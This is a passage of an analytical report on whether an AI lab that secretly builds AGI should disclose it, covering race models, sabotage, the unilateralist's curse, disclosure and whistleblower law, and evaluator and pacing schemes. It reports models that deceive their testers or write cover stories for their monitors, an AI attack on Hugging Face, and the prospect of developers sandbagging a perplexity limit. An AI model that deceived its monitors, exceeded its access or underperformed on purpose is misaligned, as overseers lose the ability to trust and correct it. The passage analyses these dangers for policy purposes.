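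The paper is probably too optimistic about inspection. Countries often fail to agree on arms control because inspections thorough enough to prove that a rival is complying would also reveal its military secrets. The paper predicts that this will matter less for superintelligence, because training it would need enormous data centres that are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. But a lab that already has AGI could run its research on the same chips that serve its customers. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing, not just count them.

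### When a moratorium pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster must be before a state would rather pause than race. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause work on superintelligence. If a racing state wins, its system has a 15% chance of escaping control and ruining both states. There is no such risk if a pausing state wins.

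A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs both states *C*, so *C* = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. Suppose state *i* wins with probability *P*, its own system would be safe with probability *s*, and its rival's would be safe with probability *r*. Its expected payoff is then:

*P*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

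*P* depends on the gap in capability, on who races, and on σ, which measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. With *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and two equally capable states, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas then give each state these payoffs:

| Cost of disaster (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
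|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. Once *C* reaches about 1.6, a state prefers to pause if its rival also pauses, and from about 8.9 it would pause even if its rival raced. Between those two values, each state's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to pause. When *C* is 2, a state needs to be about 79% sure that its rival will pause before it prefers to pause too, but when *C* is 5 it needs to be only about 20% sure.

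A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause, but not its rival. With a capability gap of 0.3, the leader would pause even if its rival raced, however small the cost of disaster (*C*). The rival would still race unless *C* was above 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%.

In the model, announcing AGI could also turn a pause into a race. When σ is 0.2, equally capable states will keep to a mutual pause once *C* reaches about 0.8, compared with 1.6 when σ is 0.1. Proof that AGI exists would lower σ by making superintelligence seem more feasible. If the announcement halved σ from 0.2 to 0.1, two such states that put *C* at 1.2 would switch from a stable pause to a race. Evidence that the AGI had deceived its testers could have the opposite effect by raising the states' estimates of *C*. A lab that announced its AGI but hid such evidence would therefore make a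 moratorium harder to reach.

The conclusion assumes that a pause removes all risk. It also assumes that the race ends with the first superintelligence, so a loser can't cause a disaster later. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. But one of their examples is Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked. The polls show that many Americans are worried, and are much weaker evidence of how a president would weigh that worry against losing to China.

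*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival can cause the catastrophe anyway. How bad the catastrophe would be therefore has no effect on when a state deploys AGI. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting preserves the peace as long as both sides can retaliate, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes each side more reluctant to strike first. The main disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is over whether one state's restraint makes anyone safer. Restraint does help if the rival will also hold back, or if the cautious state might still win the race.

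### Whether China is racing

The United States has much less reason to race if China isn't racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and notes that neither country guards its AI work as closely as the nuclear powers guarded their nuclear work. The US government has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, and it helps them argue against regulation.

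There is some evidence that China is racing. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to reach superintelligence. But a company's ambition doesn't show that the Chinese government has ordered a race. China may also have fewer chips than its leaders would like, in which case its slower progress is weak evidence of their intentions.

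Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race. But they think it's implausible that an opponent would be certain to race, and that China would be more likely to race if America did. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, which weakens the main reason for taking the risk.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead to work on safety succeeds only if China doesn't attack first, the United States can then persuade or force China to accept a safety regime, and the US government wants one. Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" makes the last condition look doubtful.

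Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, the moratorium paper and the paper on triple risk, so the agreement among these replies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

Even countries that are racing can share ways to prevent accidents. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a lab's home government might let it publish alignment techniques but nothing else.

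### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that is losing the race could try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then use cyberattacks or missiles against its power plants or data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to dominate the others.

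Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. A state planning sabotage must therefore find the project and judge how close it is to succeeding. If the state acts too late, the sabotage fails, and acting on a false alarm may start a needless war.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that states would bomb a rival's AI project. Cyberattacks might not stop such a project, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many politicians, who may be unwilling to risk nuclear war over it. But they might take that risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

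Announcing AGI could give a rival country a reason to attack. Suppose the rival believes that an attack would halve its chance of being dominated but carry a 5% risk of nuclear war, which it considers twice as bad as domination. It would then favor attacking if it thought its chance of being dominated was above 20%. A lab that boasted of an enormous lead could raise that estimate from 10% to 30% and make an attack seem worthwhile.

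Keeping the AGI secret would prevent a national race only if a rival country's spies didn't discover it. If they did, the secrecy might look like preparation for a takeover. The rival's officials would also have to guess how powerful the system was, and fear might lead them to overestimate it.

An attack would achieve less once the AGI existed, since the lab could keep copies of the weights in many places, but destroying the lab's data centres would still slow its progress towards superintelligence. A lab that announces its AGI should therefore consider what its rivals will think it plans to do next. A claim that the AGI is already designing its successor would probably alarm them, but a credible promise not to build a superintelligence in secret might reassure them.

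### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down AI development. On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". The next day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

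China has presented itself as a supporter of international rules, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A country that is behind gives up little by taking this position, because shared rules might also restrain the leader. Still, the position is more useful to a foreign lab hoping for an agreement than an open Chinese declaration of a race.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the US-China talks on AI in a speech on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi were due to take the talks further in Shenzhen later that month. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment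 to slow AI development.

The incident channel may also carry few reports. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. A likely incident would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. An AGI that stayed quietly inside a lab would not count as an incident, however powerful it was. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

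The US interventions of June 2026 restricted who could use models from Anthropic and OpenAI but left both companies free to train successors. That makes the interventions weaker evidence that Washington will put safety first than is sometimes assumed, although they do show that officials can act within days, against a major company's wishes, when they think a model is dangerous. The order to Anthropic may have slowed its research a little, because its foreign employees lost access to the models for two weeks. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run was a more direct attempt to slow down.

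A government that wanted to win a race could have done the same things in June, since keeping the best models from foreigners protects a lead. An order to stop training a model, or to stop using it for AI research, would be better evidence that Washington would accept a delay for safety. No such order has become public.

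## Who has the right to decide

A lab that has privately built AGI can decide whether to publish its results, but having the system doesn't give it the right to decide for everyone else. Other labs may secretly face the same choice, and people outside these labs would have to live with the consequences.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five labs have each secretly built AGI, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Every lab cares only about the common good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten labs, it rises to about 65%.

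When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic of them, not on their average opinion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

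In their model, each lab's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error. The results below measure the true value in standard deviations of that error. One standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error.

| True value of publishing | Chance that a given lab wrongly favours it | Chance that at least one of five publishes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% |
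| −1.28 | 10% | 41% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% |

Labs are most likely to take a harmful step when the harm is mild, because a careful lab can easily mistake mild harm for a benefit. The numbers also depend on the labs making mistakes independently. Labs that read the same papers and hire each other's staff will often make the same mistakes, and if all five always agreed, the chance of publication would fall back to 10%.

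Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project, faced this kind of choice in 1939, when he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He assumed that other physicists could work this out too, but at first he told nobody. After war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. credit this with setting off the British project. Rotblat came to believe he had overestimated the German threat.

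When a disclosure is beneficial, it helps that any lab can make it alone. Suppose publishing a safety technique would be good, and each of the five labs independently has a 10% chance of wrongly withholding it. The chance that all five withhold it is one in 100,000. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that if one state solves the alignment problem and shares the solution, others will probably adopt it.

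*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies the curse to deploying AGI. In its model, the worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason a developer has to deploy first if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. The developers most worried about safety may therefore race the fastest. The paper departs from the original model, which assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, but the behaviour it describes is plausible. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and the two companies have competed closely ever since, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts.

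### How labs could correct for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to counter the unilateralist's curse, in which an action that any member of a group can take alone gets taken too often. Under this principle, each member becomes reluctant enough to act alone that the curse is offset. The simplest way for labs to follow it is to share their evidence and reasons with each other. But a lab can't ask its rivals whether to reveal its AGI without telling them it has one, and it may not know which rivals to ask.

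A lab can also correct its judgement by itself. Its decision to publish matters only if every other lab stays silent, so it should consider whether their silence would suggest that it is too optimistic. In one of the paper's examples, a single lab should publish if it estimates the value of publishing to be above zero. If there are two labs, each should publish only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and if there are four, only if its estimate is at least about 1. To make this correction, a secretive lab would have to guess how many other labs there are.

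This correction helps, but not as much as voting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a case in which 15 people can each publish a risky paper, and each has a 75% chance of judging it correctly. If they all act on their first impressions, somebody will publish a harmful paper almost 99% of the time. If they take into account that nobody else has published, and consider withholding a harmless paper as bad as publishing a harmful one, each person who favours publishing should do so only about 15% of the time.

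The post's formulas then give a 43% chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper and an 18% chance that nobody publishes a good one. A majority vote would reduce both figures to under 2%. For the five labs with a 10% error rate, a vote would cut the chance of harmful publication from 41% to just under 1%.

Biologists have shown that scientists can agree to wait for a joint decision. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. They could do this because they knew who was doing the research. AI labs that hide their results can't make such a joint decision afterwards, but they could agree beforehand on who will decide.

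If a vote is impossible, a lab could imagine how one would go, or follow laws and customs that already settle the matter. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, since tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else, though this rule wouldn't protect the group from that person's bad judgement.

### When deference protects a bad secret

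The curse can also block a good decision. Suppose publishing would be beneficial, but five executives must all approve it and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them stops it is 41%. Requiring unanimous approval therefore replaces a bias towards publishing with a bias against it.

Deferring to colleagues can have the same effect. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledged that conformity can help groups that are already too powerful, such as mafia bosses whose cartel would collapse if any of them left.

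*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has mostly helped people. It quotes the original authors' concession that, historically, their principle might not have helped. The original authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past scholars deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful correction.

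That second reply matters for a secret lab, where confidentiality agreements, valuable shares and loyalty to colleagues already discourage employees from speaking. Asking them to defer even more could worsen the bias. The curse is a much stronger argument against putting the weights online, which nobody could undo, than against telling an inspector about a possible danger.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that society often manages the curse without anyone thinking about it. For example, he wrote that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. He thought the curse was most serious for new technologies, badly regulated ones, and small chances of extreme harm, and he expected future AI to combine all three. A lab can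 rely less on its own judgement if a competent institution will check its work.

### What people exposed to the risk are owed

A vote among five labs would still leave out almost everyone who might be harmed. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that two out of three agents vote for, but that nearly all of the millions of people affected oppose. They suggest that it may be morally better to count everyone affected, though they don't settle the question.

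*Democratising AI* (2023) argues for making release decisions collectively, because competition and money can push a company to act rashly. It also distinguishes spreading control of a technology from deciding democratically whether to spread it. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing its models as a way to disperse control over AI, but this doesn't explain why his company should have made that choice for everyone. The same objection would apply to a lab that published AGI for the same reason.

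People may have a right to know about a danger even if they have no vote. A company that exposes people to a grave risk should let them protect themselves or object, and they can do neither if they don't know about it. In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier AI bill.

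American law already gives the public a right to know about dangerous chemicals. After a leak of poisonous gas killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress required factories to tell emergency planners and the public about the hazardous chemicals they store. A company can withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but not its effects on health, and it must identify the chemical to a doctor who needs the information to treat a patient.

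A right to know about a danger doesn't include a right to the means of causing it. People who live near a factory can demand to know whether it stores poison gas, but not how to make the gas. Likewise, the public could have a right to know that an AGI exists, how dangerous it proved in tests, how its safeguards failed and what the lab plans to do with it, but not to have its weights or training method. The lab might also have to withhold a detailed account of how the AGI broke into a computer.

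A defender of secrecy can answer that the news might put people in more danger by starting a race. If so, the people at risk have a reason to want silence, at least for a while. But the lab gains money and power from silence, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the news would add to the danger. The knowledge also has to be useful to the people who receive it. They can't move away from an AGI as they could from a chemical plant, so they would mainly use the knowledge politically, by voting, protesting or pressing for an inspection. To do that, they would need to know before the important decisions had been made.

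### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report on a model's uses and risks when it "deploys" the model, which means giving it to outsiders to use. Lending it to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A lab that keeps its AGI to itself therefore doesn't have to publish this report.

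California requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without supervision, or escapes control. Developers must also publish their general procedures for managing these risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights.

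Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These incidents include catastrophic harm of the kind described above, and death or injury resulting from the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

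The unreleased models that, according to Mills's sources, write cover stories for their monitors might meet that last definition. OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face might not meet any of the definitions, since it caused no known injuries and probably far less than $1 billion in damage.

These reports don't amount to publication. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and allows only state staff who need the internal-use summaries to read them. The state may share incident reports with the governor, legislators or federal officials, but the law doesn't mention sharing the summaries. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators may receive incident reports with alleged trade secrets removed. From 2027 the state will produce a yearly report on incidents that doesn't name the companies.

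New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the Act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law, and also requires confidential quarterly summaries about internal use. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, a shorter deadline than California's. Large developers must also file an ownership statement. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover an AGI that never left California.

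| Rules | What the lab owes for an internal model | Deadline for serious incidents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk summaries, normally quarterly | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency |
| New York, RAISE Act | Quarterly risk summaries | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | Department of Financial Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency |
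| EU code of practice | Unclear before release | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office |

According to the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, incident reports will help the government monitor advanced capabilities as they emerge. Yet neither state requires a lab to report a new capability as such. A lab could have AGI, conclude that it posed little catastrophic risk, and send officials a summary that did not use the term.

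California's law has other gaps. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so an AGI project run for the Pentagon might not have to report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes, based on its revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million. Both states can accept an equivalent federal report in place of their own incident reports. This would spare labs some duplication as more states take up the subject, such as Illinois with its SB 315.

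SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A lab may therefore decline to discuss its AGI, but it can't tell the public that the system is harmless when its own tests show otherwise.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the EU threshold or learning that it will.

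It is less clear whether this covers a model that nobody outside the lab can use. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market. Its preamble exempts models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A lab could argue that an AGI doing AI research is exempt. The argument would be much weaker if the AGI also helped run a service that the lab sold in Europe.

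A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories agree to give the European AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model. They also agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death. They need to publish summaries of their risk reports only where this would help people assess or reduce the risks.

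### When the lab has shareholders

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, so American securities law now affects what it can keep secret. AGI would surely matter to its share price, but a listed company doesn't have to reveal everything investors would like to know. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main antifraud rule to sue over pure silence, but they can sue over a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. If the company had AGI, an executive could refuse to discuss unreleased models, but she couldn't tell investors that it had nothing much better than its current products.

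The company also has to word its warnings to investors carefully. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that Google's parent company could be sued for describing a security risk as hypothetical after it had occurred. A lab that warned investors its models "could" escape control, when one already had, might face a similar claim.

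Nasdaq's own rules go further and require prompt disclosure of information that would probably affect the share price, but a company may wait if it has a legitimate business reason and can keep the information confidential. A leak would make that exception much harder to use. If a thief copied the weights and the company judged the theft important to investors, it would normally have four business days to disclose it, though the US attorney general could allow a delay for national security or public safety.

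A listed lab can still show its AGI to outside evaluators who agree to keep it confidential, but it generally can't tell favoured investors without also telling the public. Employees who know about the AGI can't trade the company's shares on that knowledge, and this restriction could reveal the secret. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. If a few dozen of them suddenly had to stop trading, their colleagues might guess that the company had built AGI.

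Listing a lab on a stock exchange doesn't give ordinary shareholders the decision. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers, but The Tech Portal reports that they control 50.1% of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as shareholders' profits. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so someone who owns no shares couldn't use it to make the company disclose its results, even if an unsafe AGI might kill her.

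### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the company can't use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

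Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director or officer accused of wrongdoing in it.

An engineer who trains the AGI but has no responsibility for safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and dangerous research may be legal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, and that its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage excludes many serious harms. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general employment law protects workers who tell a public body about a substantial and specific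 danger to public health or safety.

Staff at a listed company also have federal protection if they report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An employee who thinks her company has lied to investors about its AGI may therefore be safer reporting the company than one who thinks it is honest but reckless.

SB 53's special protections don't cover talking to the press. The employees who described unreleased models to Mills would have been better protected if they had told the attorney general instead, but the public might then have learned nothing.

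## Arrangements between full publication and secrecy

A lab can tell a few outsiders about its AGI or publish a limited amount of information about it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began trying such arrangements with their unreleased models. AI labs could also borrow methods from other fields.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and whether they are aligned. Amodei published the essay on 12 September, two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI then made the same commitment.

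On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

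Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish its review.

If Anthropic built AGI in secret, METR's team should learn of it early. They would be less likely than Anthropic's staff to fool themselves about its safety, because evaluators aren't allowed to own shares in the company or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic would still keep most of its method secret. But the evaluators couldn't stop the company from using the system, so the company's leaders would have as much power as before.

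The ban on seeing the architecture could keep METR from learning about a serious safety problem. For example, if Anthropic redesigned its models so that they no longer reasoned in words people can read, the models would be much harder to monitor, but the redesign would be a trade secret. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. METR therefore depends on Anthropic to recognise when a secret is important for safety.

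Redactions would be less effective at keeping an AGI secret. If Anthropic deleted every reference to the system and METR complained publicly, outsiders would guess that the company was hiding something important.

Six people also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison with bank examiners weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. He would treat the six as a pilot.

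The companies also choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies' commitments but says neither has given the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends a weaker version of this arrangement across the industry. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports.

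The accord covers training, so it applies even to a model the lab never releases. It should stop a chief executive from hiding a dangerous system from the board. But the signatories don't promise to tell the public or the government what their models can do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so a company could pick a lenient auditor. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

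### A published measure of progress

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Altman wants them to discuss perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's private perplexity figures from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. To calculate log-perplexity, OpenAI takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct token and averages −log *p* over a text the model has never seen. A lower score means better predictions. The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

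If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as AI researchers usually do, its scores correspond to these typical probabilities (geometric means):

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
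| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last row's range, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, much as it recently did in mathematics. He expects AI to help alignment research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

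He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. After reaching the milestone, they would set a new limit.

Rivals can learn from OpenAI's figures how far it has got, but not how it got there. Pachocki admits that publishing them puts OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the graph even includes an unreleased model. A lab with a secret AGI could likewise publish the system's score without releasing it. Governments could then see that progress had sped up, and rivals would have something definite to negotiate over.

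But a lab could build AGI without its perplexity score showing it. Perplexity measures pretraining, and according to thezvi, OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training, such as the reinforcement learning behind o1. A lab that had reached a perplexity limit could stop pretraining, continue with reinforcement learning, and perhaps build AGI without breaking its promise.

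Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Measuring error per character instead of per token would remove the differences due to tokenization. A neutral body could also run every company's model on a secret test text, since outsiders can't check a score on OpenAI's private code. It would have to guard against developers deliberately underperforming, because under a limit a worse score lets them continue development. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

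On 30 November, Altman and Brockman built on the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limiting how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. They complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards, and that its pause in September hurt its competitive position.

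Neither the statement nor Pachocki's essay gives a number for the first limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the statement doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement. So far, OpenAI has published a measurement and said it wants an agreement. If its rivals don't publish their own measurements, they will know more about OpenAI's progress than OpenAI knows about theirs.

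### An announced delay

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's statement, Amodei explained in his second essay how Anthropic was slowing down. The six-week delay applies only to pretraining its next frontier model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues, and that Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to be kept on computers with tightly restricted access.

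Separately, Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Headlines about a delay to "the next model" blur this with the delay to pretraining. Delaying pretraining postpones a stronger model for everyone, including Anthropic, whereas holding back a finished model widens the gap between what insiders and the public can use.

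Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for security and safety research if staff have confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

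A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a lab takes 120 days to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. If the lab must wait before using each new model for this work, its progress changes as follows:

| Wait after each model | Day on which the fifth model is ready | Most models possible in a later year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | No limit |
| 14 days | 289 | 26 |
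| 60 days | 473 | 6 |
| 90 days | 593 | 4 |

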